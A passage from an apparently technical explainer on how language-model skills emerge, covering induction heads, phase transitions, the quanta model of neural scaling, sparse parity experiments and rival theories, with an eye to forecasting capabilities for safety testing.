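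Standard transformers use softmax attention, whose weights are all positive and sum to 1. More weight on the previous token therefore leaves less to spread evenly, so a single number describes the balance. The theory gives a landscape with two valleys, one for even attention and one for copying. With little data, the valley for even attention is deeper. At about 300 training sequences, the copying valley becomes deeper and the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying, which is a first-order transition. Networks trained with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, showed a sharp fall in loss at about the same point. The theory also tracked how that point moved with the sequence length *L* and the vocabulary size. The number of training sequences at the transition grows roughly as *L*(ln *L*)².

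Linear attention, a simpler version used mostly in theoretical work, leaves out the softmax step, and networks that use it learn more gradually. Once the network has a small amount of data, attention spread evenly across tokens grows continuously from zero. Beyond about 400 sequences, attention shifts gradually to the previous token. The amount of data needed for copying also grows with sequence length *L* in this version, as *L*^1.5.

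Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax attention the system gives "no precursor signal". That seems to conflict with the gradual progress that Gopalani and Hu measured, but the two results concern different axes. Gopalani and Hu followed one network during training, whereas Lavie and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data. The difference matters: Gopalani and Hu's network used linear attention and still learned abruptly over training steps, although linear attention gives a gradual course in the data-based theory. (Their tasks differed as well.)

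The data-based result is closer to what a safety tester would worry about, because it involves fully trained models on either side of a threshold, and those below it show little sign of the skill. But Lavie and colleagues could calculate the threshold because they knew the task and the network exactly. "No precursor" therefore applies only to someone who can measure trained networks but lacks a correct theory of the skill. Their calculation is also for a single head trained directly to copy, in an idealised limit of long sequences and very wide models, and they have not yet extended it to the full two-layer circuit.

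### Beyond copying

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same bottleneck in language models. Besides repeating a long sequence, they tested their Pythia models on three other tasks:

- completing a word with the token that followed its first part earlier in the prompt;
- continuing a numbered list;
- naming the right person in a sentence where John and Mary are together and John gives something to someone.

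A skill counted as present once the correct token was the model's first choice. These skills appeared as abruptly as copying did, and their timing varied between random seeds in the same way. Even small models learned early to complete the repeated word, but most runs at around 124 million parameters still could not name the right person.

To find the cause, they took the first checkpoint at which a model had the skill and the one just before it. They ran the earlier model with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later model's, changed nothing else, and recorded how much the correct token's probability rose. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by the increase. When they transferred the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. One head was not enough; in the copying task, for example, the model needed both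 a previous-token head and a copying head.

This is good evidence that the right attention patterns were the last thing the model lacked. The earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right place. But the experiment doesn't show what had developed before that checkpoint. Most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is almost as much text as the whole window Olsson and colleagues observed.

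Each of the main tests also used a single prompt. Performance on different prompts for the same skill improved at different training steps, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise less steeply than the score on any one of them. The prompts still relied on many of the same heads. In the largest models, the sets of top heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance.

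Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks that each have one. The first amounts to many sparse parity puzzles at once, one for each output bit. They used 16 input bits, with three relevant to each output. The loss fell in separate steps, each occurring when the network found the right inputs for one output. The order varied from seed to seed.

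The number of relevant bits (the sparsity of the pattern) strongly affected difficulty. With eight input bits, the networks could learn every version. With 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half the inputs. With 32, they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. Patterns that use about half the bits are also the most numerous. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, compared with 560 ways to choose three.

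The second task tested the effect of context length. Each example is a series of rows of coloured cells, where each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The rule varies, so the network has to infer it from the earlier rows. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced a plateau followed by a sudden drop, and with 512 cells per row the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. Nudging the networks' attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps for every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly left the plateau unchanged.

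So the same rule could be learned gradually, suddenly or not at all, depending on how much text the network had to search. The architecture mattered too. More attention heads improved performance on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned way of mixing positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. A forecast based only on how hard people find a skill would leave out both the amount of text and the architecture.

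In both artificial tasks, though, the correct positions to attend to were always the same. An induction head has to find them from the content of the text, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

### Can other skills be expected to follow?

Induction heads are unusually easy to forecast. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that their timing depends on the batch size *B* (sequences per training step) and the context size *C* (tokens per sequence), but not on the number of parameters. Their formula for the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form is

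*N* ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38.

For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the formula's predictions of when the phase change occurs had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, it predicts the change at about 0.8 billion tokens. The formula may be less accurate for other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts 0.4 billion tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. Their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

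Aoyama and colleagues also found why induction heads are so common. They trained models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads did not form when the combination of the two was too low. Ordinary text repeats phrases often enough for induction heads to form in nearly every language model, but it may contain far fewer examples of a specialised skill.

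Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models with about a billion active parameters each and found that induction circuits formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training. In OLMoE, which trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, they were already present at the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. The circuit then kept changing. Of the heads that were in it either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times.

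A large model goes through the phase change that forms induction heads long before its release. The previous release went through it too, so induction heads cause no jump from one release to the next, however abruptly each model learned them. A hazardous capability would surprise testers only if it appeared late enough in training, or depended strongly enough on scale, for one release to lack it and the next to have it.

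Some changes in attention come late. Xu also tracked heads that direct much of their attention to the first token of a text. In OLMoE, several middle layers had such heads by the first published checkpoint, but the third layer had none until about halfway through training. However, a late change in one layer is only weak evidence that a whole skill could arrive equally late.

The change also isn't equally abrupt in every model. In OLMo 1B, the share of all heads that attend in this way rose from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, the share rose gradually.

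The cause of the suddenness may carry over to other skills. A skill could appear suddenly if it needs several parts that are useless separately, or an attention pattern that is hard to find in a long text. Breaking into a company network might involve steps like that, such as connecting two details far apart in long system records, but none of these experiments tested anything so complex. Such a skill would also be harder to notice during training than copying, which helps with so many tokens that its arrival leaves a bump in the overall loss. Olsson and colleagues expected even the arrival of arithmetic to have too small an effect to see there.

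## How can many sudden gains add up to a smooth curve?

Most skills help a model predict far fewer tokens than copying does. A network could therefore learn thousands of them abruptly, at different times, while its average loss fell smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model meant to explain both the regular scaling laws and the sudden gains on particular tasks.

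### Three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues call the unit of learning a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in indivisible packets. A quantum is a piece of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a small algorithm, that a network has either learned or not learned. They propose that:

1. Predicting text, like many other prediction problems, breaks down into a list of quanta, and a network's loss depends on which of them it has learned.
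2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Greater scale takes the network further down the same list.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

The use frequency of a quantum is the share of training tokens that it helps the model predict, not how often a particular phrase occurs. A quantum for adding three-digit numbers helps wherever such a sum appears, even if no sum appears twice.

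The claim that all networks learn the same skills in the same order is strong because it rules out a large network solving a problem differently from a small one. This may have happened in some of the experiments on quiet features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scale might completely change what networks learn.

### From use frequencies to scaling laws

Number the quanta from the most to the least used. The use frequency of quantum *k* is

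*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all *k*, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow one.

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the average loss on those tokens from *b* to *a*. A network with the first *n* quanta has a loss of *a* on the tokens that depend on them and *b* on all the others, so its mean loss is

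*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large *n* it is close to the integral of *k*^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which gives

*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The left-hand side is the excess loss, the part that further learning could remove. It falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. The exponent is α rather than α+1 because the loss depends on all the missing quanta, not just the next one.

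To get a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues then ask how many quanta a network can learn with a given amount of each resource.

- **Parameters.** If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* quanta.
- **Data.** If a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum's use to learn it, then the rarest quantum it can learn from *D* tokens is the one for which *Dp*ₙ = τ. Since *p*ₙ is proportional to *n*^−(α+1), *n* is proportional to (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)).
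- **Steps.** If the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, the same algebra applies with steps in place of data.

| Resource | Quanta learned grow as | Excess loss falls as | Exponent at α = 0.083 | Exponent at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *N* | *N*^−α | 0.083 | 0.40 |
| Data, *D* | *D*^(1/(α+1)) | *D*^−α/(α+1) | 0.077 | 0.29 |
| Steps, *S* | *S*^(1/(α+1)) | *S*^−α/(α+1) | 0.077 | 0.29 |

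The exponent is smaller for data and training steps than for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more text to learn but no more parameters to store.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed with little change to the result. Michaud and colleagues repeated the derivation for a case where missing a rare quantum carries a larger penalty than missing a common one, and found a power law with a small logarithmic correction. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that the parameter law still holds approximately when quanta differ at random in how many parameters they need, as long as the average number is the same all the way down the list.

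Treating parameters and data as separate limits is harder to defend, because in practice a larger network learns more from the same text, as Michaud and colleagues point out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore gives a joint formula in which parameters and unique data together set the number of quanta learned. The formula interpolates smoothly between the two separate laws, but the quanta model does not determine that form.

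### The millionth quantum

Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models of increasing size, leaving out a seventh, the largest, because it did not fit the trend. If the quanta model is right, α is 0.083 and ζ(α+1) is about 12.6, which gives the following use frequencies.

| Quantum | Tokens on which it helps | Share of tokens whose quantum is still missing once the network has learned it |
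|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 13 | 92% |
| 1,000th | 1 in 22,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 40 million | 30% |
| 1,000,000,000th | 1 in 71 billion | 17% |

Suppose that learning the millionth quantum cuts the loss on the tokens that need it from 5 to 0, so the probability of the correct token rises from under 1% to nearly 100%. The mean loss then falls by about 0.0000001. Michaud and colleagues evaluated Pythia on about 10 million tokens of test text, and there is a 78% chance that no token in a sample of that size depends on this quantum. A network could therefore learn the skill suddenly and completely without visibly changing its mean loss.

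A great many such steps in succession form a smooth curve. Going from one million quanta to two million removes about 6% of the excess loss in a million separate steps. Progress is also slow because the exponent is small, and halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

### Five hundred puzzles at once

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that combines many sparse parity puzzles, which they called multitask sparse parity.

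Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it indicates which of 500 subtasks the network must solve. Each subtask has its own set of three task bits, and the correct answer is whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. With α = 0.4, subtask *i* appears with a frequency proportional to *i*^−1.4. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000, or roughly one example per training batch of 20,000.

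They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, with fresh examples at every step. In separate runs, they fixed the network's size and trained it repeatedly on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

Within a run, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common subtask to the rarest, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Across finished networks, each subtask also had a rough threshold in parameters, and another in data, below which networks did not learn it and above which they did. So these skills appeared suddenly with scale as well as during training, whereas larger and smaller language models all acquire induction heads early in training. The difference arises because the smaller networks never learned the rare subtasks.

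The pattern was noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. But the runs that varied the amount of data all used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how much a subtask's threshold varies by chance.

The mean loss followed approximate power laws in parameters, data and steps, but the exponents did not match the predictions well:

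- For steps, the prediction was 0.29 and the measured exponent was about 0.45. The time needed to learn a subtask grew as *p*ₖ^−0.81 instead of *p*ₖ^−1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. That accounts for only part of the gap, since it would raise the exponent to 0.35. The length of the list probably matters too. With only 500 subtasks the excess loss has to reach zero eventually, and by the time a network has learned 100 of them, the curve is already about twice as steep as it would be for an endless list.
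- For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. The number of subtasks learned did grow roughly as predicted, provided the researchers counted those that a network learned late in training. But they measured the loss at the point in each run where it was lowest, which came before the network had learned all the subtasks it eventually would.
- For parameters, the exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's size affects how well training works as well as how much the network can hold.

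The experiment is good evidence that sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve in a real network. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their power-law frequencies into the data.

Michaud and colleagues assumed how long each quantum takes to learn. Nam and colleagues later solved a simplified version of multitask sparse parity exactly and derived the scaling laws for time, data, parameters and compute, including the constants in front of the power laws. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) instead analyses a two-layer network that has to find many separate directions in its input. The loss due to each direction stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops sharply, and the drops add up to a power law if the strengths of the directions also follow a power law. That derivation starts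 from the idealised assumption that learning one direction does not interfere with learning another.

### An earlier model, and a problem of evidence

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derived the data law before Michaud and colleagues found it with the quanta model. The paper studies a learner that can only memorise. The learner receives labelled items one at a time and stores each of them, so it errs only on items it has never seen. If item *i* has frequency θᵢ, the expected error after *n* examples is the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^*n* over all items. When the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent α+1, the error falls as *n*^−α/(α+1), which is the data law. Statisticians had already used an equivalent model to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

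Hutter's model amounts to setting τ to 1, since a single example is enough. The value of τ strongly affects how sudden a gain looks across datasets. The chance that a rare item has appeared at least once in a random dataset rises from 10% to 90% as the dataset grows 22-fold. If a network needs 100 examples, the chance that the dataset contains enough of them rises by the same amount over a 1.3-fold increase in data, and if it needs 10,000, over a 1.03-fold increase. In the quanta model, then, a skill that takes many examples to learn should have a sharp and repeatable threshold, while one that takes only a few should appear at widely varying amounts of data.

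Hutter also showed that the shape of the error curve depends on how the item frequencies are distributed. If *m* items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−*n*/*m*). If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error follows a power law with an exponent of 1, far above the exponents measured for language models. In his model, exponents that small require a long tail of rare items. He called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning and did not consider the number of parameters. He also did not know whether the relation between the two exponents would hold outside the model.

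The power-law scaling of real language models is weak evidence for quanta unless there is independent evidence that use frequencies also follow a power law. According to *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), step-like gains can add up to any curve that only goes down, so the theory could have fit any other such curve too.

Gradual learning can also produce the same curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) compares three mechanisms that lead to power laws: a long tail of rare situations, a mixture of learners that improve at different speeds, and an error made up of many parts that each shrink at their own constant rate. The last involves no sudden gains. Because the curves have the same shape, Novikov concludes that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve. Evidence for discrete learning has to come from individual skills or tokens.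 For example, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to the loss on single tokens.

### Forecasting from use frequencies

Michaud and colleagues suggest that someone could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training text. They don't work out a procedure, but one follows from the data law, *D* = τ/*p*:

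1. Choose a skill that models already have and whose use frequency is known, and find out how much data they needed to learn it. If it helps on one token in 10 million and models learn it after 100 billion tokens, then τ is 10,000.
2. Estimate the use frequency of the skill in question, say one token in a billion.
3. Divide τ by that frequency. The skill should appear at about 10 trillion tokens.

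A skill that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times the data. A quantum's place in the list is proportional to *p*^(−1/(α+1)), so at α = 0.083 the rarer skill is 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times further down the list and needs about 8.4 times the parameters. If both data and parameters are limiting, compute has to grow about 84-fold, which would take about 33 months at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates.

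This kind of forecast would be valuable if it worked, because it does not require any early sign of the skill. Researchers cannot extrapolate from test scores while every model scores zero, but they could count uses of the skill in the training text before any model has learned it. The method still needs to be tested on a skill that models have yet to learn.

The quanta model also predicts how sharp the gain will be. A capability that depends on one quantum should jump. If it depends on several that each improve the score a little, Michaud and colleagues expect a sharp rise when those quanta are close together in the list and a gradual one when they are far apart. If the use frequencies of ten quanta span a factor of 100, models would learn them over a 100-fold range of data. If the frequencies are within 20% of one another, models would learn all ten within a 1.2-fold range, and the capability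 could easily go from absent to complete between two releases.

The hardest step is estimating the use frequency. This requires the number of tokens that a model predicts better if it can carry out a computer intrusion, which could be much smaller than a count of documents about intrusion would suggest. A tenfold error in this number means a tenfold error in the forecast. It is also unclear which quanta to count. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the ones they find often don't correspond to skills people can recognise.

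The same work criticises the assumption that skills are independent. Michaud and colleagues concede that a network may be able to learn some quanta only after others. If so, how often a skill is used determines only the earliest point at which it could appear, and a rare prerequisite could delay it.

Errors in the exponents also build up over long extrapolations. The theory predicts that a subtask 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many steps, but the exponent of 0.81 measured in the sparse parity experiment implies about 270 times as many. A forecast based on the theory would have placed the subtask's arrival almost four times too late. The parameter forecast could instead be too low. If rarer skills also tend to be more complicated, and the parameters a quantum needs grow with the square root of its place in the list, a skill ten times rarer needs about 24 times the parameters instead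 of 8.4.

Finally, developers choose the training text, so they partly control how often it uses each skill. Doubling the share of text that exercises a skill halves the total data needed to learn it. Developers may have good reason to do this for rare skills. Novikov worked out the best mix of training examples for a learner like Hutter's that will face four situations, the rarest 5% of the time. With only five training examples, the best mix leaves that situation out. With 20, it gets about 20% of the examples, four times its natural share. A forecast based on last year's training text could therefore overestimate the data needed to learn a skill several times over, even if the quanta model were exactly right.

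## Do language models really learn in discrete units?

In ordinary text, unlike in multitask sparse parity, nobody knows what the separate skills are, or whether there are any. One way to look for them is to compare how well models of different sizes predict individual tokens, instead of averaging the loss over all tokens.

### One token at a time

Michaud and colleagues ran Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on their 10 million tokens of test text and recorded the loss on every token. The loss drops at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it falls gradually across several sizes.

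The simplest version of the quanta model doesn't allow for the second pattern. If each token depends on one quantum, its loss is either high or low, so a histogram of the losses should have two peaks, but Pythia's doesn't. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and more tokens have them in larger models, but the other tokens have a wide range of losses. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%.

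Michaud and colleagues explain this with a distinction from genetics. A token is monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum, and polygenic if several quanta each lower its loss. Predicting the last word of a rhyming couplet, for example, may depend on grammar, the poem's subject and sound. If models learned to use each of these at a different size, their loss on that word would fall in three steps as size increased.

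This explanation is hard to test, because enough small steps can reproduce almost any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating learning as smooth might be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta.

The sharp drops are also weaker evidence than they look. Each model size had only one training run, so some drops could be noise. Among millions of noisy curves, a few will look like jumps by chance. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud wrote that with other random seeds, many of the sharp drops become partial progress.

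The scoring objection does not apply to these curves, which measure loss. Michaud's essay also answers the objection with multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single letter, so a jump can't come from multiplying the probabilities of many tokens. But the model gets credit only if it ranks the correct option first, which can also make steady progress look sudden. The reply is therefore strongest for tasks where the probability of the correct letter jumps as well.

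### Looking for quanta in gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta themselves. They assumed that if a model uses the same internal part to predict two tokens, adjusting that part should affect both predictions. Their method has three steps:

1. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter in the model.
2. Measure the angle between the gradients for each pair of tokens.
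3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens whose gradients point in similar directions.

They applied this to the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens it predicted with a probability above 90%. With 400 clusters, many of the clusters made sense. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason. One cluster contained number sequences, such as numbered lists, where the next number differed but the rule was the same.

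If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should reflect how often the quanta are used. Given the parameter exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts that cluster size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Some of the curves did not look like clean power laws.

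The method puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if all tokens were monogenic, although the loss curves suggest that most are not. The researchers had to choose the number of clusters, and the method required so much computation that they could use only a small model. They also used only tokens that this model already predicted well, which leaves out the rare skills that matter most for forecasting. Even perfect clusters would show only that a trained model has separate skills, not whether it learned any of them suddenly.

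### Splitting the loss on a single token

If a token depends on several skills, its total loss may hide the moment when the model learned each one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the effects of these skills in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. The movement of a model's parameters during training can be split into movements in different directions, just as a walk north-east can be split into a walk north and a walk east. Their method, POLCA, estimates how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement in each direction. It uses the directions in which the loss surface is most strongly curved at successive checkpoints. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

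The first test of POLCA used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced clusters that reflected the position of the digit in the answer but not whether the sum involved carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these clusters involved a carry, while in one POLCA cluster, 97% did. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

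They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster involved predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results support the idea that a smooth loss can hide separate skills, but they are weaker evidence that the skills arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the 36% figure describes when the curves bend but doesn't measure how sharply they bend. For each direction, the researchers also excluded the tokens whose loss that direction had increased, nearly half of the tokens in the addition task. A token's loss can therefore fall along one direction while rising along another, leaving the model no better at predicting the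 token.

### An exponent that does not fit

The quanta model predicts that if the parameter scaling exponent is α, the data scaling exponent will be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Researchers can check this prediction without identifying any quanta.

The best-known measurements come from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their version is

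*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366.

| | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by the quanta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| New fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |

The original fit came fairly close to the prediction, but in the new fit the data exponent is about five standard errors too large. In his essay, Michaud raises this mismatch as a difficulty for the theory.

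The size of the mismatch may depend on the formula. The Chinchilla law adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong. Across hundreds of training runs, increasing both together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would predict. They proposed

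*L* = (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k* + *E*,

which reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. The quanta model leads to a formula of this type if parameters and data jointly limit the number of quanta. Suppose that 1/*n* = *a*/*N* + *b*/*D*^(1/(α+1)), where *n* is the number learned. The excess loss is then proportional to that sum raised to the power α. Exponents fitted with one formula don't carry over to the other, so a fair test would fit the joint version directly. Videau and colleagues did not test the quanta model.

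The Chinchilla exponents also affect forecasts based on use frequency. The parameter exponent of 0.348 is about four times the 0.083 measured on Pythia, probably in part because the Chinchilla formula subtracts a minimum loss of about 1.8 that scaling can't remove. If α is 0.35, the millionth quantum helps on about one token in 440 million, compared with one in 40 million if α is 0.083. The cluster sizes don't show which value is right, because their measured slope of −1.24 is within 0.2 of both predictions, −1.08 and −1.35.

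### Learning one skill at a time

The mismatch might come from the quanta model's assumption that a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and found that the rarer task took only about twice as long. The network started to make rapid progress on the rarer task just as it finished learning the other. They called this the domino effect.

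The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, explains this. In plain gradient descent, a rare skill has a small gradient and therefore develops slowly. Adam, the optimiser used here, rescales the steps. In an extreme version called SignGD, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill's gradient determines the direction for almost every parameter. Once the network has learned it, that gradient nearly disappears and the rare skill develops at full speed.

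The domino model simplifies this further. The network learns skills one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps, so the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. If data grows in proportion to steps, the domino model fits the revised Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 much better than the quanta model does. Liu and colleagues note the agreement but do not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

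On multitask sparse parity, Liu and colleagues measured exponents between the predictions of the quanta and domino models when they used the best-performing Adam settings. At α = 0.4, the measured delay for a subtask ten times rarer was 6.5-fold, while the quanta model predicts a 10-fold delay and the domino model a 5.2-fold one.

In the domino model, later skills are also learned more suddenly. The hundredth skill goes from 10% to 90% while total training time grows by a factor of only 1.008. In the two-layer S-curve, this factor is the same for rare and common skills. But in Liu and colleagues' simulations, the strict sequence held mainly for the first few skills, and only when their frequencies differed greatly. Other skills overlapped and developed more smoothly, so 1.008 is an idealisation.

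### Skills that build on other skills

In both models, the order of learning depends only on frequency. Liu and colleagues tested a case where one skill could build on others. A network had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the third task just after mastering the first two. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later.

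Training on simpler tasks can determine whether a network learns a harder one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) used four simple tasks, each the parity of a different set of four bits, and a composite task, the parity of all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

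A forecast based on frequency of use would predict the opposite, because the composite task made up only a fifth of the examples in the first case and all of them in the second. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) expressed this dependence as a formula in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The priority of a quantum is *p*/κ, where *p* is its demand (the share of examples that need it) and κ is its conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows). Learning it takes time proportional to κ/*p*. For example, computing *x*⁸ is hard to learn from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since squaring three times gives *x*⁸.

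In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on 64 tasks of equal complexity, each the parity of two bits, and varied only demand, with task frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The loss on each task dropped sharply, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell much more smoothly. The transition in the average loss took 22.6 times as long as the median task's transition. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs, with new seeds or with the frequencies reassigned among the tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency therefore predicted the learning order only roughly, even though the tasks looked equally hard.

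A second experiment shows how to test the polygenic explanation. Each of its 32 tasks combined a parity unique to that task with one it shared with several others. Minniti and colleagues calculated from the task's rules that a network that had learned only one of the two parts should have a loss of exactly half a bit. The loss on one task did pause near that level. The network had learned the first part by step 750 but did not solve the whole task until about step 11,400. They showed this for only one task in a single run. No such calculation is possible for ordinary text, because nobody knows what the parts are.

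The order in which networks learn dependent skills also changes with the training data. In a two-level hierarchy of tasks, networks never learned an advanced task before its basic one when advanced tasks were 1.1 times as common as basic ones. When advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned the advanced task first in 73 of 96 cases. Whether a basic skill is a prerequisite may therefore depend on the mix of training data.

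Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a small transformer that had learned to write numbers as English words. They described how each training step affected each prediction using 13 units, each either needed for a prediction or not. These units accounted for 45–53% of the variation in each layer. Thirteen components that did not have this restriction and could have negative effects accounted for 75–79%. Much of what happened during training therefore did not fit the on-or-off description, even on a task with simple rules. They have not applied the method to natural language.

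### Refinement without units

A rival theory explains scaling laws without discrete skills. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as approximating a smooth function. In their theory, scaling depends on the data's intrinsic dimension *d*, the number of independent ways in which the examples vary. Photographs of a chair may each have a million pixels, but if only the camera angle, distance and lighting change, the photographs vary in just a few dimensions.

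A simple version of the argument divides the *d*-dimensional space of possible examples into *N* regions, one for every few parameters, and fits a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a region is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). The error of a straight-line fit grows with the square of the width, so the squared error grows with its fourth power. The loss therefore falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.348 would imply that text has about 11 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.083 would imply about 48.

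Sharma and Kaplan tested the relation on networks trained to imitate other, randomly generated networks. This let them vary the dimension and measure it separately from the scaling exponent, and the results agreed with the theory. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

On this view, a larger model learns a more precise version of what a smaller one learns, so the loss on most tokens should fall gradually. This prediction fits the loss on a typical token in the Pythia models better than the simplest quanta model does, but the theory does not explain why induction heads form so abruptly. Each theory could describe part of what a language model learns.

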